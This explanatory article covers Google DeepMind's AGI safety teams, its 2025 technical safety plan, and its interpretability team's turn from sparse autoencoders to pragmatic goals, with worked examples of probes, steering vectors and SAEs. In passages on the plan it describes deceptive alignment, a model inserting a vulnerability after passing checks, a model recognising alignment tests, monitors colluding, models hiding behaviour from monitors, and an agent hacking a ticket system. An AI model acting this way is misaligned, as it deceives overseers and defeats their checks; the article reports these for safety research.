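# Google DeepMind's AGI safety agenda and its turn toward pragmatic research goals

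## Google DeepMind's safety teams and the ideas they work with

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence unit, formed in 2023 by merging the London company DeepMind with the Google Brain group. It develops the Gemini models and has a team that works to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a technical plan for preventing such harm. Around the same time, its interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, cut back work on the method they had spent much of 2024 on. In December 2025 they announced that they had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and would instead work on problems where progress would help safety sooner and be easier to measure.

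### The teams and their leaders

In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT), led by Rohin Shah, as the company's main team for technical research aimed squarely at existential risk from AI. Existential risk usually means the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, by Farquhar and Shah (2026), advertises jobs mainly in London and San Francisco.

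ASAT works in seven areas. One group monitors and contains AI agents, and another, called "deep alignment", works on the training of current Gemini models. Other groups work on interpretability, alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model would misbehave if it could), and amplified oversight (using AI to help people judge outputs they could not judge alone). Causal alignment, the most theoretical area, studies what experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs and goals. Frontier safety involves assessing whether Google's strongest models could do severe damage and preparing precautions.

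Neel Nanda leads the interpretability team. Google DeepMind's *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is hiring* describes an applied interpretability subteam that Arthur Conmy runs day to day, with its members reporting to Nanda.

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) describes a somewhat different structure, with the team split into AGI Alignment (which included interpretability) and Frontier Safety. It lists four leaders, Anca Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, with DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as executive sponsor. The team belonged to a wider AI Safety and Alignment organisation under Dragan, which also handled safety training for the Gemini models of the time. Frontier safety work centres on the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and deciding what precautions follow. A small team wrote the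 first version, but by July 2026 many teams across Google shared the work, Shah and Farquhar report.

In 2024 the AGI safety team had 30 to 50 people, depending on how the team is defined. It had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, which compounds to about 90%. Neither of the July 2026 posts gives a newer headcount. The interpretability researchers dropped their main method soon after the team had nearly doubled. This is some evidence against the idea that a shrinking budget forced the change, but only weak evidence, because the growth figures cover the whole team, not just interpretability.

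Google DeepMind's leadership changed in August 2026. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who had run Google DeepMind, told staff that Hassabis would become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over Gemini development, frontier research and the Gemini app, and reports to Pichai. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described the move as formalising Hassabis's shift away from daily management. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned the safety teams in his message.

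DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes a second reorganisation. The "AI safety team" in the title is a roughly 90-person AI responsibility team, not ASAT. Google planned to move it in early September into the organisation that handles its lobbying and public policy, and some employees worried that the team would lose independence.

Committees sit above the research teams. In April 2025 Legg led an AGI Safety Council that recommended safety measures. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes an AGI Futures Council, with members from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board, and a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases.

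### Misuse and misalignment

The 2025 plan concentrates on two kinds of risk, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for instance to mount a cyber attack. Misalignment is when the system itself acts in ways it knows its developers did not intend. Because this definition requires knowledge, it excludes ordinary errors, such as bad medical advice from a model that has the facts wrong.

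*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which announced the plan, uses a looser wording, describing a system that pursues a goal different from human intentions. Its example is an assistant that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to get seats other people already hold. It also describes a harder case, deceptive alignment, in which a system becomes aware that its goals differ from its instructions and deliberately tries to get around the safety measures. Ordinary testing is weak against such a system because it would behave well during the test anyway. This is the main reason safety researchers wanted to look inside models.

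### Activations, linear probes and steering vectors

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer until it produces an output. The intermediate numbers are called activations. For each fragment of text, a large language model computes a list of perhaps several thousand numbers at every layer. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, but two dimensions are enough to show how the basic tools work.

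Suppose researchers want to detect harmful requests. They collect activations for requests whose nature they already know. The harmless ones average $(1, 1)$ and the harmful ones average $(4, 5)$. The difference between these averages is $(3, 4)$, an arrow of length 5, and dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one:

$$w = (0.6,\ 0.8)$$

To score a new activation $a$, they take its dot product with $w$, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up:

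$$w \cdot a = 0.6\,a_1 + 0.8\,a_2$$

The harmless average scores 1.4 and the harmful average 6.4, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 3.9. A new request with activation $(2, 4)$ scores $1.2 + 3.2 = 4.4$ and triggers a warning. Another, with activation $(5, 0)$, scores 3.0 and passes. Its first number is higher than the average first number for harmful requests, but only the position along the chosen direction affects the score.

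That is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a chosen property. They often find the direction and the threshold together by logistic regression, a standard statistical method for separating two labelled groups, instead of subtracting averages. Either way, using the probe takes one dot product per activation, which is negligible computation compared with running the model.

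The weakness of probes is that they depend on how well the labelled examples are chosen. If every harmful request in the training set was also rude, the direction might track rudeness, and the probe would miss a polite request for something dangerous. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists the need for carefully chosen data among the field's unsolved problems, along with the fact that probes detect correlations rather than causes.

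A steering vector uses the same geometry to change behaviour. Instead of measuring how far an activation lies along a direction, researchers add or subtract a multiple of that direction while the model is running:

$$a' = a + \alpha w$$

Setting $\alpha = -3$ for the request at $(2, 4)$ changes its activation to $(0.2,\ 1.6)$ and lowers its score from 4.4 to 1.4, the harmless average. Every later layer computes from the altered numbers, so the model may respond as though the request were harmless, but this has to be tested by experiment. If the direction only correlates with harmfulness, moving the activation along it may do nothing useful or may disturb something else.

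### What mechanistic interpretability offered safety

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Sharkey and colleagues, including Nanda and Conmy, distinguish two approaches. In concept-based work, researchers start with a named concept and look for something in the network that corresponds to it, often with a probe. In reverse-engineering, they first break the network into parts, then hypothesise what each part does and test those hypotheses.

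The case for the more laborious approach is that a network may use concepts nobody has thought to look for. Researchers trained one small model on modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2), and it solved the problem with a Fourier transform, a signal-processing technique that a person would be unlikely to use for such a sum. The researchers understood the method only in retrospect. Individual neurons are also hard to interpret, because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. This problem led researchers to sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each item will match one human concept.

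For safety, the main appeal of ambitious reverse-engineering was that it might detect deception. An honest model and a deceptively aligned one might give identical answers on every test, but their internal computations should differ somewhere, because only the deceptive one computes how to appear trustworthy. Someone who could follow the computation could, in principle, find the difference. Probes are poorly suited to this because training one requires labelled examples of real deception, which a model that deceives well does not provide. A near-complete account of the network would not need those labels, so reverse-engineering could seem worth years of work even to people who cared only about safety.

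The worry had become a practical problem by 2025. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from rival company Anthropic, got a perfect score on existing alignment tests largely because it recognised them as tests.

Nanda had changed his mind about how much understanding would be enough before the team's announcement. By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, he no longer hoped that the field would fully reverse-engineer AI models. He thought that identifying 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, would still help a good deal if other techniques filled the gaps. This partial understanding would give a much weaker guarantee against deception than full reverse-engineering, since a dangerous plan could be in the part nobody can read.

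### Chronology

- 2024: The interpretability team concentrated on sparse autoencoders. It published two improved designs and released Gemma Scope, an open collection of sparse autoencoders for two of Google's smaller models.
- March 2025: The team reported mostly negative results from attempts to use sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, and moved most of its effort to other topics.
- 2 April 2025: Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, its plan for severe risks from AGI.
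- Start of December 2025: The interpretability team published two posts, one on its new way of choosing problems and a companion on the research areas it favoured. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, presented both in a talk.
- July 2026: Shah and Farquhar confirmed that the interpretability team still followed the pragmatic approach, and wrote that ASAT as a whole now put more weight on getting its work into Google's products. Farquhar and Shah added that the overall plan had changed little in outline since 2025.
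- August and September 2026: Besides the reorganisations at the top, two members of the AGI safety team announced that they had left. Raj, in *Google DeepMind researcher quits, says AI may cause 'immense harm'*, reported that Josh Engels had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Bilal Chughtai resigned too, and DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) records his call for AI companies to slow their race.

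Alex Turner, who helped pioneer steering vectors, also resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026. Shapira recounts in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* that Turner left because of the company's contract with the Pentagon. All three departures came after the change in interpretability research, so they cannot have caused it, though they do provide some context about the company where it took place.

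### Four possible causes

Among the possible reasons for the team's change of course, its experimental results are the closest in time. The team tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, got poor results and cut back its work on them that same month. If the results were the main cause, other groups running similar tests should have had similar trouble, and the team should have dropped what failed and kept what worked. There is some sign that the team did so, since it later released a second Gemma Scope for outside researchers. But the results concern one method and do not show that complete reverse-engineering is impossible. Google DeepMind concedes that more ambitious goals might still succeed with time and investment.

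Google's corporate situation could also explain the shift to pragmatic goals. A company racing to ship Gemini has obvious uses for a probe that catches dangerous requests and is cheap to run, and fewer uses for a theory of how networks compute. If so, the new projects should favour product needs, and interpretability groups at companies under different pressures should have kept the older ambition for longer.

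Expected timelines may have mattered as well. In the December post, the team considers AGI within two to five years likely enough to favour work that would produce results in that period. It also maintains that its argument does not depend on short timelines, because short feedback loops would be worth having even if AGI were 20 years away. Checking whether Google DeepMind's other slow, theoretical safety research shrank at the same time would help test whether timelines mattered.

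Changes in the models may also help explain the shift. Earlier models showed little scheming or evaluation awareness (a model recognising that it is being tested) for researchers to study. By 2025 such behaviour appeared in systems that companies were about to release, and a team might have started studying it even if sparse autoencoders had done moderately well. If this explanation is right, the new projects should depend on behaviour that the models of early 2024 did not show.

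These causes can also act together. A disappointing year with one method matters more to a researcher who expects AGI in three years than to one who expects it in thirty, and it matters even more when a newer model provides something better to work on.

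## The 2025 plan for AGI safety and security

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AGI. The document is over 100 pages long and has 30 authors, including Nanda, Conmy and Turner. They call it a roadmap with many unsolved problems and expect to revise it.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" defines severe harm as an incident large enough to significantly harm humanity. Human extinction qualifies, while a fatal car crash does not, because such crashes happen regularly. The paper leaves it to society to decide where between them to draw the line. Developers of most technologies can release a product in stages and fix problems as they appear. That approach doesn't work for a harm humanity might not recover from, so the paper calls for precautions before the evidence is clear.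 Because precautions based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or counterproductive, the plan is to work now on risks from capabilities that researchers can already foresee and to postpone the rest, including the risks peculiar to superintelligence.

The announcement by Dragan and colleagues used the ordinary definition of AGI, but the plan by Shah and colleagues uses a stricter one. It concerns "Exceptional AGI", a system that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, a podcast interview with one of the plan's co-authors soon after publication, Filan objected that this could be a very low bar, since anyone who learns ten words of an obscure language knows it better than 99% of people. Albanie replied that the comparison group is people who already have the skill, so a system's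 English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate adults.

Filan also wondered what the document was for, since most of it would be familiar to anyone in AI safety. Albanie thought a lack of surprises might be a sign that the field had matured. For him, the useful part of writing it was identifying the assumptions behind the team's research and asking what evidence supported them.

### Five assumptions

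"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" assumes that the current paradigm will continue, with developers improving AI by putting more computation and data into learning and search and by finding better algorithms. The computation used in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Sevilla and colleagues, whose analysis the paper relies on, judged that a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be technically feasible by 2030. Assuming continuity lets safety researchers design methods for systems that learn from a training signal. If progress stalls, much of this research will be less relevant, but much of the danger will also be gone. A new paradigm would be worse, because DeepMind would have to rethink its approach.

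When Filan asked what would count as a new paradigm, Albanie said that AI development could abandon transformers, the standard design for language models, and still be within the current one. He said evolutionary search might also fit, but uploading human brains would not. Defining the paradigm this broadly makes it easy to believe that it will continue, but, as Filan noted, a looser assumption can justify less research.

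A second assumption is that AI will keep improving after it reaches human level. It passed that level in chess long ago. The best program's rating is 3643 and Magnus Carlsen's peak was 2882, which gives the program an expected win rate of 98.8%. A person cannot reliably judge the work of a system that far ahead, so the authors want AI to help judge it. They think AI will eventually have to do most of the intellectual work of safety research.

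Google DeepMind's safety researchers are very uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive, but they find it plausible that it will by 2030. Their 2025 plan therefore takes an "anytime" approach, made up of measures that a developer could put in place quickly if necessary.

They also take seriously the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. Their argument uses a model from growth economics. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software and $I$ the research effort that goes into improving it. The growth rate of $A$ is

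$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

where $\theta$ is a constant, $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power $c$, then better software means more research effort, $I = cA$, and the growth rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

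Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$. If $\lambda/\beta$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the model produces runaway growth without any new chips. If the ratio is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Erdil and colleagues, DeepMind's main source here, put the ratio at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away. Their median estimates in several other fields were above 1, but the difference from 1 was not statistically significant. The model overstates growth by ignoring the computation that experiments need, and understates it by holding the supply of chips constant. DeepMind concludes that runaway growth is plausible, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

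The last assumption, approximate continuity, makes an experimental approach to safety possible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that general capabilities will improve fairly smoothly as computation and research effort increase. DeepMind's researchers searched for tasks on which a model had jumped from guessing to over 90% accuracy and found only a few. Their two examples, from GPT-3 and GPT-4, each involved roughly a tenfold increase in training computation. If progress is this smooth, researchers can test a method on today's models and learn something about the next few generations, without needing a method that would work on an arbitrarily powerful system.

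But progress that is smooth relative to research effort can still be extremely fast in calendar time if AI supplies the effort. Filan pressed Albanie on this, pointing out that people need time to run an experiment, think about the result and build a fix. Albanie answered that the checks would have to become more and more frequent, and that development would have to stop if safety measures could not keep up. He accepted that in the fast scenario AI systems would need to do much of the safety research, even though automating that research is not the plan's primary aim. This answer is coherent, but it depends on a company being willing to stop while its competitors continue. The plan treats that kind of race as a governance problem and leaves it out of scope.

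### Four kinds of risk

Shah and colleagues sort risks by who, if anyone, intends the harm, because different kinds of risk need different defences. Besides misuse and misalignment, they discuss mistakes and structural risks. An AI system makes a mistake when it unknowingly causes harm, for example by overloading a power line that it didn't know needed maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where no single one is at fault. For instance, humanity might gradually hand over political and economic decisions to AI without anyone having chosen that outcome.

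The plan has no technical strategy for mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, already works well when there is no adversary. It names two settings where a mistake might still be catastrophic: military use, and AI research that produces a technology whose danger nobody recognised. Structural risks are out of scope because they often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer cannot create alone.

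The boundary between misalignment and mistakes depends on what it means for an AI system to "know" something, which the plan defines very broadly. Harmful behaviour is misaligned if it results from something in the system or its training that the designers would not endorse. The model counts as knowing the reason for its behaviour if researchers could train a probe to predict that reason from the activations, even if the model cannot put it into words. If a system tells a joke about death to someone at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, the joke is a mistake. On this definition, misalignment is a property of the model that researchers could in principle find by examining the model alone.

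Deceptive alignment is the greatest concern in "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security". In the paper's example, developers reward a programming system for each piece of code the company deploys, and the system learns the goal of getting code deployed instead of writing good code. It behaves well while people are checking, then uses the extra permissions it has earned to insert a vulnerability that lets it deploy any code it produces. Deceptive alignment requires a flawed reward, an ability to plan, and a training process that happens to produce an undesirable long-term goal. The paper describes planning ability as very likely and flawed rewards as hard to avoid. It rates the chance of such a long-term goal anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, and DeepMind had not yet seen an example.

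Filan pointed out that the categories overlap. If a misaligned system asks another AI for dangerous information, the second system is being misused by the first. Albanie agreed and said the plan does not deal with what a dangerous request from an AI would look like.

### Defences against misuse

To address misuse, the plan starts with threat modelling, which means working out who might cause severe harm with an AI system and how. The developer uses this to set a capability threshold, the level at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to do damage. It then tests the model on safer stand-in tasks. Testers have to try hard to bring out the model's full abilities, because users may later find ways to improve its performance. In one case, researchers improved a model's performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times by giving it tools and better prompts.

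Only models above the threshold need special defences. The developer trains them to refuse harmful requests, but the authors doubt that this can ever be fully reliable, because a decade of research and more than 9,000 papers have not made image classifiers robust to deliberate attack. Deleting the dangerous capability would be better, but nobody knows how to do it properly. So the developer also monitors use and reserves the most dangerous capabilities for vetted customers. It must also protect the model's weights (the numbers that define it), since someone who steals them can train the refusals away. Outside the company, AI could help repair vulnerable infrastructure before attackers get equally good tools.

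The plan's options for monitoring already included probes, a practical use of one of the simplest interpretability tools. Probes take little compute to run and are easy to retrain or make stricter. Slower language-model classifiers can then check the uncertain cases.

These defences work best against dangers that somebody has already thought of. Filan raised Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which microwaving sand makes a powerful explosive. If an AI revealed something like that to its users, developers would not yet have trained it to refuse or known what to monitor. Albanie agreed that this would weaken the defences and said that developers must keep looking for new threats. Filan suggested that a company with the most capable model might find them first, though this would help only a company with such a lead.

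### Two lines of defence against misalignment

The first line of defence against misalignment is to train a model that has the intended goals. This requires good feedback, which becomes difficult to give once the model understands things its human judges don't. The goal of amplified oversight is feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the model's reasons for an answer and had unlimited time to think about it.

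The plan's preferred method is debate, in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers and a person decides who is right. For example, a lawyer would need a very long time to check an AI-drafted contract of several thousand pages, but could quickly assess a few lines flagged by a second AI. Complexity theory gives the idea some support. With two perfect debaters, a judge limited to a manageable amount of computation can settle problems thought to be far too hard for that judge alone, because the debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments.

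Debate has been less impressive in practice. Zachary Kenton, one of the plan's authors, and his colleagues found that it had no significant advantage over asking a weaker model to judge the question directly, unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In another experiment, training models to debate improved the judge's accuracy by about 4%. Debate also has a theoretical problem. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into many parts so that neither side knows which part is wrong, leaving the honest debater with nothing specific to attack. The plan includes debate mainly for its theoretical properties, and it acknowledges both problems.

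Good feedback on the training examples is not enough if the model behaves differently elsewhere. Robust training addresses this by searching for situations where the model fails and adding them to its training. The plan includes a separate step between feedback and robust training, which is to apply the feedback efficiently. Filan thought this step was not clearly distinct from robust training, and Albanie conceded the point.

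The second line of defence assumes that the first has failed. The developer treats the AI like an employee who might be working against the company, limiting its access and watching what it does. Cheap monitors check everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable and expensive ones. The authors warn against also using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal, because the model may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. (Google DeepMind's later work on models' written reasoning deals with a similar danger.)

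Only the first line of defense, alignment, helps with building safe successors. An aligned model would try its best to align the next one, whereas a contained but misaligned model might do alignment research badly in ways that are hard to detect. The authors expect that people will eventually depend on AI for this research, so containment can't permanently replace alignment.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. For misuse, the developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability. If it can't show this, it can argue that a determined team of testers could not get past the defences. The testers get advantages, such as full knowledge of how the defences work, to make up for their limited time.

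For misalignment Shah and colleagues describe four arguments:

| Safety case | What the developer argues | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inability | The model could not cause severe harm even if it tried | May stop applying soon as models improve |
| Control | People would notice a harmful action and prevent the damage | AI monitors might collude with the model |
| Incentives | Training favoured the intended goal | Nobody knows how to show that training covered enough situations |
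| Understanding | Analysis of the finished model shows that its outputs will be safe | Current techniques are far from good enough |

In the control case, testers act as a misaligned model and try to cause a harmless equivalent of real damage. Better oversight and robust training would strengthen the incentives case. Only the understanding case needs interpretability, and it comes closest to the goal of ambitious reverse-engineering. The authors considered an inability case appropriate for the models of early 2025, so Google DeepMind was not waiting for interpretability to justify the systems it had at the time.

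### What the authors wanted from interpretability

The plan classed interpretability as an "enabler", a field that could strengthen the other defences. DeepMind hoped it might expose a model that only pretends to be aligned, show whether a model's explanation reflects its actual reasoning, and give human judges more information. DeepMind also wanted to use it to investigate failures, monitor deployed systems and help testers find weaknesses. But it judged the field "still quite nascent", with no applications this important yet, and concluded that interpretability needed significant investment in basic science.

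These uses need very different levels of reliability. A rough technique can suggest why a model failed, because researchers can check the suggestion in other ways. A decision to release a powerful model needs far more certainty. The authors guessed that high-confidence techniques would bring the greatest benefits, but of the seven techniques they rated, five were low-confidence, two were medium and none was high. The low-confidence techniques included probes, which they rated as needing few resources, and dictionary learning (which includes sparse autoencoders), which they rated as needing many.

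Those ratings make sparse autoencoders hard to justify when researchers already know what they are looking for, since a probe takes fewer resources and gives at least as much confidence. The remaining argument for them is that they might find concepts nobody has thought of. The paper treats this as a benefit and discusses the hope of listing every feature in a model and checking for dangerous ones, though it describes that goal as probably unachievable with current techniques.

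They thought much more highly of simpler methods. In the chapter on training, they describe existing interpretability methods as more than good enough to provide useful information, citing a probe that was at least 95% accurate in conversations where a model had a reason to lie. So they were pessimistic about certifying a model as safe, not about interpretability in general.

Filan asked why interpretability deserved more basic research, rather than being abandoned, after years without a crucial safety application. Albanie said it was not clear that researchers had exhausted what more effort could achieve, and that the benefits would be very large if the field succeeded. He added that advances in scale might open up questions that nobody could study before. These reasons would support almost any unproven research with large possible benefits, so they do little to show that reverse-engineering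 was the right kind. More revealingly, he also said that the team lets its researchers' own judgement about what is promising shape its direction. If so, the programme could change because the interpretability researchers changed their minds, without any new instruction from above.

### Pragmatism before the December announcement

The plan already favoured methods that fit current AI development. Shah and colleagues write that they focus on measures developers can easily apply to existing training pipelines, and that they prioritise research areas with some empirical support. They consider slower projects, such as formal methods and the science of deep learning, worth funding but leave them out of the plan. Within interpretability, they exclude attempts to build models that are understandable by design because they consider this approach too risky and unproven.

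Pragmatism was therefore stated policy for Google DeepMind's AGI safety work eight months before the interpretability team announced its change of direction. Interpretability was a partial exception, because the plan still called for basic science there and predicted that the largest benefits would come from high-confidence understanding. In December the team moved its work closer to the policy in the plan, which two of its leading members had coauthored with colleagues.

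The preference also probably predates the negative results on sparse autoencoders that the team published in March 2025. The chapter arguing for an anytime approach cites a forecast as it stood in late October 2024, and Albanie recalled writing part of the assumptions late that year. The authors could have revised the text afterwards, and they may have known about early results before publication. Still, they justify the preference by the possibility of powerful AI by 2030, which supports the explanation based on timelines. They add that this focus is appropriate for the main safety programme of a company developing frontier AI. That could reflect commercial pressure, but a company that may have to make a powerful model safe at short notice would need such methods even with no products to sell.

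## The sparse autoencoder programme of 2024

### Superposition

Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A leading explanation for such mixtures is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions in activation space, one for each concept.

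In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced superposition in a tiny network trained to store five features (properties of the input) in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

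Overlapping directions interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature present at strength 1 makes each neighbour appear present at $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$. A simple cutoff can remove these false readings. But if two non-neighbouring features are present together, each reads only $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$, while the absent feature between them reads $0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62$. Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely present, because such combinations are then rare. Higher dimensions also leave far more room for features, because a space with $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$.

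Elhage and colleagues hoped to get a complete list of a model's features, which the 2025 plan later discussed as a safety check. One way was to train models without superposition, but this would probably make them perform worse. Another was to take an ordinary model and find its feature directions afterwards. This problem was already known in mathematics as dictionary learning. Given many activations, the task is to find a large set of directions such that each activation is roughly a sum of only a few of them. They warned that nobody would know how many features to look for, and that a large model would require an enormous amount of computation.

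*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., October 2023) applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer language model and split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of them interpretable. Nanda's team took up the method, and in a 2024 progress update Google DeepMind listed the team's two main goals as doing basic science on sparse autoencoders and scaling them to larger models.

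### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes one activation $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, and rewrites it using a dictionary of $M$ directions, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) call these learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the features the model is thought to use. It is an open question whether the latents match those features.

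The encoder gives every latent a score:

$$z = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}$$

An activation function then turns most of the scores into zeros. The early versions used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so $f = \text{ReLU}(z)$. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its remaining score and adds up the results:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

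Training adjusts the weights $W$ and biases $b$ to make a loss as small as possible:

$$\text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second, an L1 penalty, encourages sparsity by increasing the loss in proportion to the total strength of the latents. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild each activation from thousands of small contributions that no one could interpret. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy.

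Lieberum and colleagues trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents on activations from halfway through Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. At that point in the network, each token (a word or part of a word) has an activation of about 3,500 numbers, from which the encoder computes a score for each latent. In one set of these autoencoders, about 50 latents are active on an average token. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, and the sum should be close to the original activation. To find out what a latent represents, a researcher reads the passages on which it is most active and looks for something they have in common.

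Each latent has one direction in the encoder and another in the decoder, so this dictionary has more than 900 million parameters. That is about a tenth as many as Gemma 2 9B has, and the dictionary covers one location in one layer. A linear probe at the same location needs about 3,500 parameters.

### Gated SAEs

The L1 penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose an activation consists of 5 units of one latent's direction and 2 units of another's, the two directions are perpendicular, and $\lambda = 1$. The correct strengths, 5 and 2, give a reconstruction error of 0 and a penalty of 7, for a total loss of 7. Strengths of 4.5 and 1.5 give an error of 0.5 and a penalty of 6, for a total loss of 6.5. Because the lower strengths have a lower loss, training produces autoencoders that systematically underestimate how strongly each latent is present.

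The team's first new design, posted in April 2024, addressed this problem. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues split the encoder's work in two. One part, the gate, determines which latents are active, and the other estimates how strong they are. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer pulls the strengths down.

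In typical settings, Gated SAEs needed half as many active latents as the standard design to reconstruct activations about equally well. Correcting only the shrinkage in a standard autoencoder gave a small part of this improvement, which suggests that most of it came from learning better directions. Each training step took 50% more computation because the method runs the decoder twice, so the team gave the standard autoencoders 50% larger dictionaries to keep the comparison fair.

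The Gated latents were not clearly easier to understand than the others. Raters, all of them authors or colleagues, scored 342 latents from 0 to 2 without knowing which design had produced each one. The Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### JumpReLU SAEs

The next design, described in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, July 2024), was simpler. It used JumpReLU, an activation function that sets scores below a threshold to zero and leaves higher ones unchanged. In the example above, suppose interference gives a third latent a score of 0.5 even though its feature is absent. ReLU would keep this false positive. Lowering all the scores by 0.5 would remove it, but would also cut the correct scores from 5 and 2 to 4.5 and 1.5. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 sets the false positive to 0 and leaves the correct scores at 5 and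 2.

They also replaced the L1 penalty with a fixed penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent, whatever its strength. Understating a latent's strength therefore no longer reduces the penalty. In this example, dropping a latent of strength $s$ adds $s^2$ to the error and lowers the penalty by $\lambda$, so with $\lambda = 1$ only latents stronger than 1 are worth keeping.

This loss is hard to train on. Training estimates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, but a tiny change in a threshold usually has no effect, because no score lies exactly at the boundary. The average loss over all activations does change smoothly with the threshold, so the team estimated the average effect from scores within a narrow window around the threshold.

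On Gemma 2 9B, at equal sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated SAEs. They were at least as accurate as TopK, a rival design that keeps only a fixed number of the highest scores, and were more efficient to train than either. However, researchers had to choose the width of the window and the starting threshold. JumpReLU SAEs also had more latents than Gated SAEs that were active on over 10% of tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret. There were fewer than 80 of them in a dictionary of 131,072. The researchers called the design "a mild improvement" over existing methods.

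### Gemma Scope

Almost any research group can make probes and steering vectors, but training sparse autoencoders takes more resources than many groups have. Most earlier sparse autoencoder work on modern models had covered only one layer, often in models that outsiders could not use. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024 to give other researchers a full set of autoencoders. It covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at three locations per layer, and selected layers of the 27B model.

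The main release has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million latents in total, though many of those probably overlap. The number of autoencoders rises to more than 2,000 if versions with different levels of sparsity are included. Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% as much computation as it took to train GPT-3, and saved about 20 pebibytes (more than 22 million gigabytes) of activations to disk. The autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B also worked almost as well on the version tuned for conversation, so researchers could use them to study a chatbot without training a new set.

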